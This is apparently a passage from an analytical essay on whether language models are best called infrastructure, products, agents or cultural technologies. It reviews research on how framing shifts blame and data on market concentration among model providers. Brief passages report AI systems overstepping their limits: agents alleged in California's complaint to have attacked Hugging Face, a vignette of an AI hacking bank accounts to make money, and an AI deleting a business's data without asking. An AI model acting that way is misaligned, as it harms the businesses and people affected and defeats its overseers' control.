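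Rights usually depend instead on whether things can go well or badly for whoever holds them. A newborn baby has rights although it can't carry out a plan or deserve blame for one. Some philosophers think a sufficiently rich form of agency could itself ground rights, but they generally mean something closer to having intentions of one's own than to finishing tasks. If OpenAI's agents had completed all of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, instead of 35 percent, they would have been better agents in the first sense, but that wouldn't have shown that they were any closer to deserving blame or rights.

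## Two other answers: a cultural technology, or a different name for each layer

Some scholars think "infrastructure", "product" and "agent" all overlook where language models come from. Developers make them from other people's writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups them with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist wrote the article, which appeared in *Science*.

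A cultural technology changes how people access what others know, as print and internet search did. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The model learned from letters by earlier applicants, and paid workers rated its answers during training. On this view, the applicant is getting help from all of these people, even though the exchange feels like a conversation with a machine.

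The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik makes the point with the folk tale of stone soup, in which a stranger promises to make soup from a stone and the villagers end up supplying the vegetables. She rejects the comparison with the golem, a clay creature that escapes its maker's control.

### Lossy summaries

A social technology coordinates large numbers of people who will never meet. Markets do this through prices. When a drought raises the price of flour, a baker uses less of it without needing to know about the drought. The price is useful because it leaves nearly everything out. Farrell and colleagues call summaries like this "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. Official statistics and election results are lossy too. They argue that the same is true of a language model, which compresses an enormous amount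 of text into a set of parameters. Unlike a library catalogue, it also lets people rearrange the material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

The omissions can do damage. For example, a market price may not include the harm from carbon emissions. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

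A language model's omissions are even harder to find, because nobody chose them one by one. Developers train models to do well on average, so the models tend to do worst on cases that were rare in the training text. Farrell and Shalizi expect this problem when governments use models to summarise public comments. Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments on a planned bridge. The model will probably summarise the common complaints about noise and traffic accurately, but it may omit the one letter from an engineer who noticed a problem with the foundations.

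### Neither agents nor electricity

Besides comparing large models to print and markets, Farrell and colleagues argue that the models are not agents. They say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Large models, in their view, are fundamentally different because they "simply sample and generate text and images", and they invent facts because they have no conception of truth or falsity. Farrell and colleagues say that scaling won't change this, although they accept that some other artificial system could one day be an agent. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

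On this view, people mistake chatbots for agents, much as they talk about what the market wants, because characters are easier to think about than large impersonal systems.

The article also distinguishes language models from steam and electricity. Electricity changed culture enormously, but a generator doesn't store or rearrange people's ideas. The classification depends on what a technology does, not how much it will matter, so Wikipedia counts as a new cultural technology even though its effects may be limited.

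Someone who accepts this distinction will look to different precedents. Electricity offers meters, wiring codes and price controls. Print offers editors, peer review and libel law, and markets offer deposit insurance and a securities regulator. The history of print also includes a conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, which has no counterpart in the power industry. Writers need publishers, but a publisher profits from getting their work cheaply. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to sharpen this conflict, because a few companies own models that process all the available writing at once.

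### What the Riemann proof changes

Farrell and colleagues made their claims about capability in March 2025, and later results count against some of them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), he posted a four-page description and held back a 250,000-page AI-generated draft that he considered "slop". The proof itself is in Lean, and the communities that maintain the language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

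A proof checker such as Lean rejects only invalid steps, and most valid steps lead nowhere. A defender of the article therefore couldn't explain the proof by saying that Claude produced valid and invalid steps indiscriminately and Lean removed the bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof takes 100 steps and that ten valid moves are available at each one. There are then 10^100 valid routes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lean would accept all of them, so something else has to direct the search towards the theorem. Alpöge supplied some of that direction, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

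"Simply sample and generate" is therefore an accurate description of the mechanism, since the model still produces one word fragment after another, but it is a poor guide to what the mechanism can do. Whether the claim about truth is right depends on what "a conception of truth" means. Claude has one, at least in mathematics, if it means being able to tell good reasoning from bad well enough to reach a new result. The proof doesn't settle whether Claude understands what it is for a statement to be true. But the article uses the claim to explain why models make mistakes, so the relevant sense is the one about ability, and in that sense the claim is too strong.

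The claim about scaling is harder to test. Farrell and colleagues use "scaling" to mean adding data and computing power to current designs. Developers have also trained models on problems with checkable answers and connected them to tools, so the proof doesn't show that scale alone was enough. Reading the claim this narrowly keeps it consistent with the proof but makes it much less useful as a forecast, because developers were always free to change more than the scale.

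The article's remark about new goals has held up best. People had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before Alpöge took it up with Claude. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) says a fellow researcher told him, within a week of the news, that AI can't be creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That seems fair, since hardly any human has posed such a question either. But the charge doesn't apply to Farrell and colleagues, who had listed the design of new goals as a mark of agents twenty months earlier.

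Most of the classification holds even if the premises about truth and scaling are wrong, because those premises support only the claim that models are not agents. The comparison with print and markets rests on the facts that developers build the models from human writing and that people use them to get at what others know. Farrell and Shalizi add that even something close to human-level AI would still produce lossy summaries. That is probably true, but it doesn't help show that such a system wouldn't be an agent, because by their own account every organism relies on simplified pictures of its surroundings. Macaques, for instance, keep track of who can beat whom without remembering every fight. If macaques can still be agents, then producing lossy summaries doesn't rule out a machine being one.

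A model can be both an agent and a cultural technology, just as a civil servant is both an agent and part of a bureaucracy. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which cites the *Science* article, combines the two ideas. It describes a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model, and also groups of agents that are beginning to collaborate at scale.

The comparison with print could weaken too. The more a model learns by trying problems whose answers software can check, the less its ability comes from summarizing human writing. Claude presumably learned most of its number theory from people's papers, but a model that learned mathematics by trial and error would have little in common with a library.

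### "Normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also object to treating AI as a separate species, but they group it with the technologies that Farrell and colleagues distinguish it from. They call both electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. They expect AI to change society through the same gradual process as earlier inventions, with people remaining in control.

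In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan divides this process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually others adapt their lives and work to them. Faster research doesn't by itself speed up the later stages.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement of the position on November 10, 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether testing could be made faster too. They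 also want society to put more effort into withstanding AI's harms, instead of relying mainly on aligning the models.

None of this requires models to lack a conception of truth, so the Riemann proof is much less of a problem for this framework. Kapoor and colleagues expected rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a proof in Lean is about as easy to verify as work can be. They see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, however, Narayanan (2026) says that a break with the past could undermine the framework. One example is recursive self-improvement, where AI automates the research that improves AI.

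The name has been less successful than the position. Narayanan had to tell his audience that he didn't mean a hammer or a toothbrush, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

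The word also doesn't settle whether a model is infrastructure, a product or an agent. The podcast Future Knowledge (2026) presented Kapoor's view as a case for seeing AI "less as destiny and more as infrastructure", but the framework is about how quickly a technology changes society and would apply equally well to a product.

### A name for each layer

We could name each part of a system according to who is dealing with it. In most of these disagreements, people assume instead that one name has to cover everything.

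| Part of the system | Who is dealing with it | Name that fits | Problems the name brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted model | A startup that builds on it | Infrastructure | Failures, price rises, withdrawn versions |
| The coding tool | The programmer who pays for it | Product | Defects, missing warnings |
| The tool while it works on the login test | The firm whose files it can change | Agent | Permissions, records, approval of risky steps |
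| The trained model | The people whose writing went into it | Cultural technology | Credit, payment, views the model leaves out |

Naming each layer separately helps anyone who has to test a system. Narayanan warns in his slides of a "big gap between models and products", because a test of the model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. For example, a model may do well on a programming exam while the startup's tool keeps sending it the wrong files.

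The scheme is harder to apply when one company owns both the model and the app. OpenAI trains models, rents them out, and sells ChatGPT and Codex. A startup and its model provider have a contract and a documented interface, so it is fairly clear who supplied what. Inside OpenAI, staff can fix a fault by retraining the model or by adding an instruction to the app, and outsiders may not be able to tell which they did. A company can also train a model to work especially well with its own tool, so that decisions about the app end up in the model's parameters. The company can also choose whichever name is convenient, calling the model infrastructure when someone complains about an answer and a product when a rival asks for access.

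One can still tell the layers apart by comparing applications that use the same model. Suppose a provider's own chatbot keeps omitting warnings about alcohol from leaflets for patients. If other firms' applications omit them too, the model is the likely source. If only the provider's chatbot does, its instructions are a more likely cause.

This comparison works only if outsiders can access the model separately. If a company keeps a model for its own app, no outside developer depends on it, and it is only a component of a product. Some models aren't part of a product either. No startup was building on the experimental models in California's complaint against OpenAI, and no customer was using them through an app, so "agent" is the only one of the three names that fits them.

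Naming the layers doesn't settle which rules should take precedence when several apply to the same company. A duty to serve every customer alike, for example, can conflict with a duty to stop dangerous uses.

### Dropping the label "AI"

A more radical proposal is to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" for all the layers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which covered programming languages, neural networks and many other topics. According to Bender, McCarthy and his colleagues wanted a name that would appeal to funders and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and generate text. Bender thinks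 the shared name is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that one technology does all of these things.

Some scholars of internet governance reach a similar conclusion by thinking about policy. In their view, what people call AI is an outgrowth of computing, a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. They argue that every problem now attributed to AI had already come up with the internet and other software. Governing "AI" would therefore mean governing chip production, cloud companies, data and programming all at once. They think describing the task this way makes it easier to see the harm to free expression and competition, and to see that no government has authority over the whole system.

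They are right that "AI" can be too broad to be much use in a law, as the definition in the United States Code shows. But they go too far in claiming that the problems are all old. Runaway programs are not new. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet and disrupted thousands of computers. He had written each of its methods for breaking in, so an engineer could find them by reading the code. If California's account is right, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did similar harm, but nobody had written out its steps, so inspecting the code in advance would not have revealed it.

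Replacing "AI" with "computing" would also make the problem of breadth worse, since computing includes spreadsheets. Where the technology matters, "large language model" is a better replacement because it refers to one kind of system. Bender lists it among the separate things that "AI" lumps together. Where the technology doesn't matter, a legislature can name the activity instead. For example, a rule about refusing loans can apply equally to a bank that uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model.

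## Whether names change how people assign trust and blame

Bender wants to drop the label "AI", and EPIC wants people to stop writing that chatbots "decide". Both proposals assume that such words affect what people believe about a system and whom they hold responsible for it. Orlowski, in *In Defence of Friction*, writes that "whoever controls the language can easily control the narrative". He argues from examples, such as chatbots that display text as though somebody were typing it.

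Researchers can test the assumption that names affect trust and blame by telling people the same story in different words and comparing their answers. In the experiments so far, wording has sometimes shifted blame, usually modestly and not always away from the company.

### Credit for a portrait

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning program, for $432,500, though it had expected about $10,000. Christie's told the public that the picture "was created by an artificial intelligence". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had printed and marketed it. Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently reused, received none of it.

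*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case. About 320 people read about the making of a similar picture. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist acting independently. Readers of the "agent" version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, and less to the person who had used the AI.

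The test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.3, a randomly chosen reader of the agent version would hold the AI more responsible than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording had no effect. Participants also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, and the shift from artist to technologist was larger there, about half a standard deviation.

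This fits poorly with the claim that human-like language protects the people who build AI, because here it protected the user and the developer got more of the credit or blame.

The experiment can't show that the word "agent" caused this effect by itself, because the two versions also described different behaviour. Readers may have been responding to the AI doing more in the version where it acted independently than in the one where an artist operated it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Behaviour matters even when the name stays the same. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system did it by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user, who had asked for nothing harmful.

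### Blame for bad medical advice

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) came closer to changing only the language. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was more often the subject of the sentence. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

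| Party | Average rating, agent version | Average rating, instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages are almost the same, and the company's average is slightly higher in the agent version, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor predicted. They still conclude that agent language made all the students hold the company less responsible. That conclusion comes from a statistical model in which the effect of the wording can vary with a student's experience of AI. In such a model, the figure for wording alone may describe students at one level of experience rather than the average student. Petersen and Almor have good reason to distrust simple averages, because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. But the medians are nearly identical too, and an effect on all the students should have shown up in them.

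Their results better support the narrower claim that students who knew little about AI blamed the model more when the wording described it as an agent. Experience made a much bigger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

### "AI employees"

Some companies have in effect begun running a version of this experiment on their own staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. One executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets.

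In the experiment that followed, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to check documents that contained deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budget documents, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. Within each field the documents were identical, but some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee called Alex had. Wiles and colleagues measured how well the managers found the errors, whether they asked for another review, and how they divided accountability. Across the whole sample, these descriptions had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome.

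The results were different for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. When the drafts came from ALEX-3 instead of a tool, these managers' accuracy score fell by about 16 percent, and the share who asked for another review rose from 50 to about 72 percent. They assigned about 42 percent of the accountability to themselves, down from 51, and about 27 percent to the AI, up from 19. Drafts from the human Alex had no similar effect on their accuracy or requests for review.

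The term "AI employee" plausibly means more to managers whose companies use it seriously. But if these managers made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, there were fewer than 200 of them, split across three versions. The versions also differed in more than the name, since managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the AI, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than one they had worked with for six months, whatever it is called.

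Retellings have already simplified the finding. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were not significant. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports 18 percent fewer errors found but omits that this figure applies to a minority of the managers.

### What people compare AI to

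In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). About 1 percent compared AI to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief.

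Over the survey period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. The survey ended before agents that work for hours became widespread, so the mix may well be different now.

The metaphors weakly predicted trust in AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Sorting the metaphors into the 20 groups explained another 3 percent, and their warmth, competence and human-likeness explained 6 percent more. People who wrote "brain" or "god" tended to trust AI more, and people who wrote "thief" trusted it less.

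None of this shows that the metaphor caused the trust. An illustrator who believes an AI company copied her work will both distrust AI and call it a thief for that reason. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause, and that answering the metaphor question first may have influenced the answers about trust.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have argued for years about whether a metaphor can change what people want a government to do. The best-known evidence comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with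 56 percent of the "virus" group. The others mostly wanted social reforms. In a second experiment with 253 people, the reports differed by only one word, and the figures were 71 and 54 percent.

Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same in both versions. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a report without either word made no difference, so the comparison with crime seems to have been essential.

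Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that other phrases in the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", were adding to the metaphor's effect. They wrote versions without those phrases, added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", and ran four experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The metaphor had no detectable effect in any experiment, with or without the supporting phrases. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading, every version increased support for enforcement, including the neutral one.

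The last experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. On a scale from 0 (all reform) to 2 (all enforcement), the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

Steen and colleagues had people rank five policies, whereas the students in 2011 wrote their own proposals. A metaphor might affect which idea comes to mind first, then lose its influence once people see the alternatives. That can't be the full explanation, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found an effect when people picked from a list of four areas to investigate. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reports new experiments, which found that opinion about crime had shifted but the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. The safest reading is that one word can matter, but its effect is fragile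 and depends on the surrounding text and the question that follows.

### "Infrastructure" and "utility"

None of the AI experiments above compared "infrastructure" or "utility" with another name for the same model, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Neither word appeared in the 20 groups that Cheng and colleagues identified. So there is less evidence about the effects of these names than about the others, even though they matter most in arguments about access.

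The missing experiment could use the clinic whose leaflet leaves out a warning about alcohol. Four groups would read about the same case, with the model called "AI infrastructure", "an AI product", "an AI agent" or just "a language model". Within each group, half would read that a nurse sent the leaflet to patients and half that the software sent it without asking, so researchers could compare the effect of the name with the effect of what the system did. Participants would rate their trust in the model and divide the blame among the provider, the clinic, its staff, the patient and the model itself.

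They would also choose between packages of rules, some with a duty to serve every customer and some with a duty to pay for defects. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this kind of choice in seven countries and found more support for regulation among people who thought AI was risky and people who knew more about it. The experiment should therefore record how risky participants think AI is and how much they know about it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two names four times out of five would take about 400 people per name, or 1,600 for four names.

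Studies should test whether calling a model "infrastructure" increases support for a duty to serve everyone while reducing blame on the provider. If it does both, the word could help a company in a lawsuit but strengthen the case against it in a hearing about access.

### Readers, legislators and jurors

A name can influence ordinary readers only through what it suggests, but if a statute defines the name, its legal effect depends on the definition. President Trump's order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but kept the old definition, so the new name may impress the public without changing any company's duties. By contrast, if a state adopted EPIC's model bill, which would make chatbots products under liability law, chatbot makers could owe damages even if every user still thought of the chatbots as friends.

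None of these experiments tested legislators or judges. Legislators usually hear several rival names from lobbyists and staff and have time to ask what each would mean, which probably weakens the effect of any one name. A name could still matter early on, when somebody decides whether to base the first draft on utility law or product law.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror explained that the AI had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

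Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror first gave 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, then changed this to 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. The company's share fell even though the AI's 15 percent had to be reassigned. If damages were $100,000 and the state reduced them by the victim's share of fault, the change would cost the victim $15,000.

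In 73 percent of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. But that count includes jurors who only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In 27 percent of the judgments, the victim or user got more fault than proportional scaling would explain.

Nguyen and colleagues never varied what the AI was called, so their experiment doesn't show that calling a system an agent costs victims money by encouraging jurors to blame something that can't pay. They found that jurors who saw the AI systems they use every day as more human-like were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI. The facts of the case seem to have mattered more. In the two cases written so that the company had contributed to the harm, jurors put some fault on the AI in nearly 40 percent of judgments, compared with 16 and 10 percent in the two where it had not.

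## Whether users depend on a model they cannot replace

Governments have mostly imposed utility-style duties on businesses whose customers badly need the service and cannot get it elsewhere. A household with only one water company is in that position, while a household that buys bread from one of six nearby bakeries can switch to another.

With language models, how easily a customer can switch depends largely on what it would have to replace. The startup with the coding tool might depend on one model because its tool works badly with any other. It might depend on one provider and be able to choose only among that provider's models. Or it might be able to use any provider's models but have nothing to sell without a language model. More competition could free the startup from a single provider, but it would still need a language model.

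### Three companies' shares

In *AI Neutrality*, Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan describe a concentrated market. According to the figures they use, Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The figures come from *2025*, a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For the report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) asked 495 decision-makers at American companies how they divided their work between models, then weighted the answers by each company's scale. Menlo Ventures published newer figures in a later edition, *2026* (2026).

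| Provider | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 69% | 88% | 95% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These three companies alone add up to about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

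Other surveys also show a few companies dominating, but they differ on which one leads. a16z, another venture capital firm, found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. As The Decoder points out, a16z invests in OpenAI, so each investor's survey puts its own company first. Ramp, which manages company expenses, has data on more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ramp put Anthropic at almost 44 percent and OpenAI at around 40 percent in July 2026.

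The market is also smaller than *AI Neutrality* says. Businesses spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025, according to Menlo. The paper's figure of $37 billion is Menlo's total for generative AI, including applications.

Shares of spending can understate how much companies substitute one model for another. Menlo found that open-weight models handled 19 percent of American companies' tokens in 2026 but received only 4 percent of the spending, because they cost less. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a company that sends half its tokens to open models spends only about 16 percent of its model budget on them.

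A provider can lose market share without losing customers. Business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled while its share fell from 21 to 9 percent.

### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. The argument that the market for language models is one starts from the cost of training a model (F) and the cost of answering each request (c). One company that answers Q requests spends F + cQ. If two companies divide the same requests, each has to train its own model, and together they spend 2F + cQ, which is F more for the same number of answers.

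Competition then makes it hard for both to survive. Both companies have already spent the money on training, so each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above c. Once the price falls to c, neither can recover F. One of them leaves the market, or foresees this and never enters, and the other can then raise its price.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, writing for Brookings in 2023, argued that foundation models have this cost structure, and that scarce talent, data and computing power also keep rivals out. Korinek and Vipra (2024) added that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year for 15 years. If that cost triples every year and demand doesn't keep up, the market has room for fewer and fewer companies. They also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on its next one,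 so its lead grows (summarized in *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*). This loop looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, since Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026.

Demand has also grown quickly, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledged it might. It rose 5.4-fold in one year, faster than their figure for growth in training costs. On those numbers alone, the market should have had room for more companies, but the top three's share increased. High fixed costs therefore probably do not fully explain the concentration.

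In 2024, the think tank RAND published an evaluation of whether the market for foundation models is a natural monopoly. According to the outline in Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, the evaluation set out general criteria for a natural monopoly, described how developers produce foundation models, and applied the criteria to the market for pretrained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Neutrality* cites RAND's work to support the view that this market has features of a natural monopoly.

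Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, object that RAND's study and others like it came before two important changes. One was the arrival of cheap models that follow close behind the leaders. Goldstein and Salib argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Each step in capability multiplies the computing needed, so a company that stays slightly behind saves most of the cost. If each step cost ten times as much as the one before, to use an invented figure, a company one step behind would pay a tenth of what the leader pays. Better algorithms lower its cost further while it waits.

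The other change was in training. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now comes mainly from training on problems whose answers software can check, and engineers can set up these problems without many users. They are replying to people who feared monopoly and expected a loop like the one in social media, in which more users supply more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users.

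They also think some market power could be useful because, as with a patent, the prospect of temporary profits gives companies a reason to invest. In their view, utility-style price controls could make models worse and more expensive.

Their argument holds only where a six-month-old model is an acceptable substitute. It probably is for the clinic's leaflets, but it may not be for a long programming task, where small differences in reliability build up over thirty steps. Many buyers do pay for the difference. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports on July 2026 data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway lets developers switch between providers. Anthropic received 65.1 percent of the spending there for 30 percent of the tokens, so its average price per token was more than four times that of the other providers combined. These customers could easily have switched models, so they seem to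 have paid the premium because they thought Anthropic's models were better, rather than because they were locked in.

Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to doubt that one company will keep the whole market. But they don't show that there is much competition to supply the best model, and they accept that only three or four companies work at that level.

### "Serial monopoly"

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a leading provider can exploit its customers even if it could lose its position with the next release. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", a market in which one provider after another takes the lead and has the benefits of monopoly for a limited time, such as the months after a major release. They think this could be worse for customers than an ordinary monopoly, because small head starts add up in a fast-moving field and a temporary lead may become permanent. Models that improve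 themselves would make a permanent lead more likely.

The shares since 2023 fit the description only loosely. OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, and Google tripled its share before losing more than half of it, so large shares have not been safe. But no company had a monopoly in any of these years. Anthropic's share grew through several rounds of new releases, which could reflect a compounding lead or simply a series of better programming models.

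A temporary lead can still hurt a customer whose commitment outlasts it. Suppose the startup spends six months building its tool around the best model, and the price doubles in the seventh. If a rival catches up in the ninth month, the startup has already paid the higher price for two months, and it still has to adapt its tool to switch.

Fable 5 gives some idea of how much a leading AI company can demand of its users. In July 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Anthropic would remove the model, its most powerful, from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use. Anthropic could make that decision alone. But according to Kitson, the economist Ara Kharazian suggested that Fable had struggled because of its cost and strict data storage terms, while OpenAI was growing faster. Some customers could evidently use another company's model instead.

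### Downloads, falling prices and switching services

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight models some months behind the leading closed ones. The leading open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

American companies have adopted Chinese open models quickly. In 2025 Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models made up about a tenth of large companies' open-model use. 岳 reports that by September 2026, 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, including 61 percent to Kimi alone. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for features its customers use, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on it. In July, DeepSeek overtook Google to become second by volume on Vercel's service.

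Prices have fallen even faster than open models have spread. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and six cents in 2024. Customers who need only that level of capability can therefore replace a supplier for almost nothing, but those who want the newest model benefit much less. In SiliconANGLE's *Why AI inference must become a commodity* (2026), chip industry executive Marshall Choy complains that companies still ration tokens because AI remains a luxury. Choy has a financial interest in selling chips, but high spending on Anthropic's models supports his point about the price of the best models.

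According to *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), services such as OpenRouter have made switching technically easy as well, and the share of large companies that use three or more model families has risen from 68 to 81 percent.

A team that uses several models may still be unable to drop one of them. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, described in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. heise online's *Changing of the guard* adds that the companies that did switch cared much more about performance than price. Teams may have stayed because they felt trapped or because their provider's next model was good enough, and the survey can't show which.

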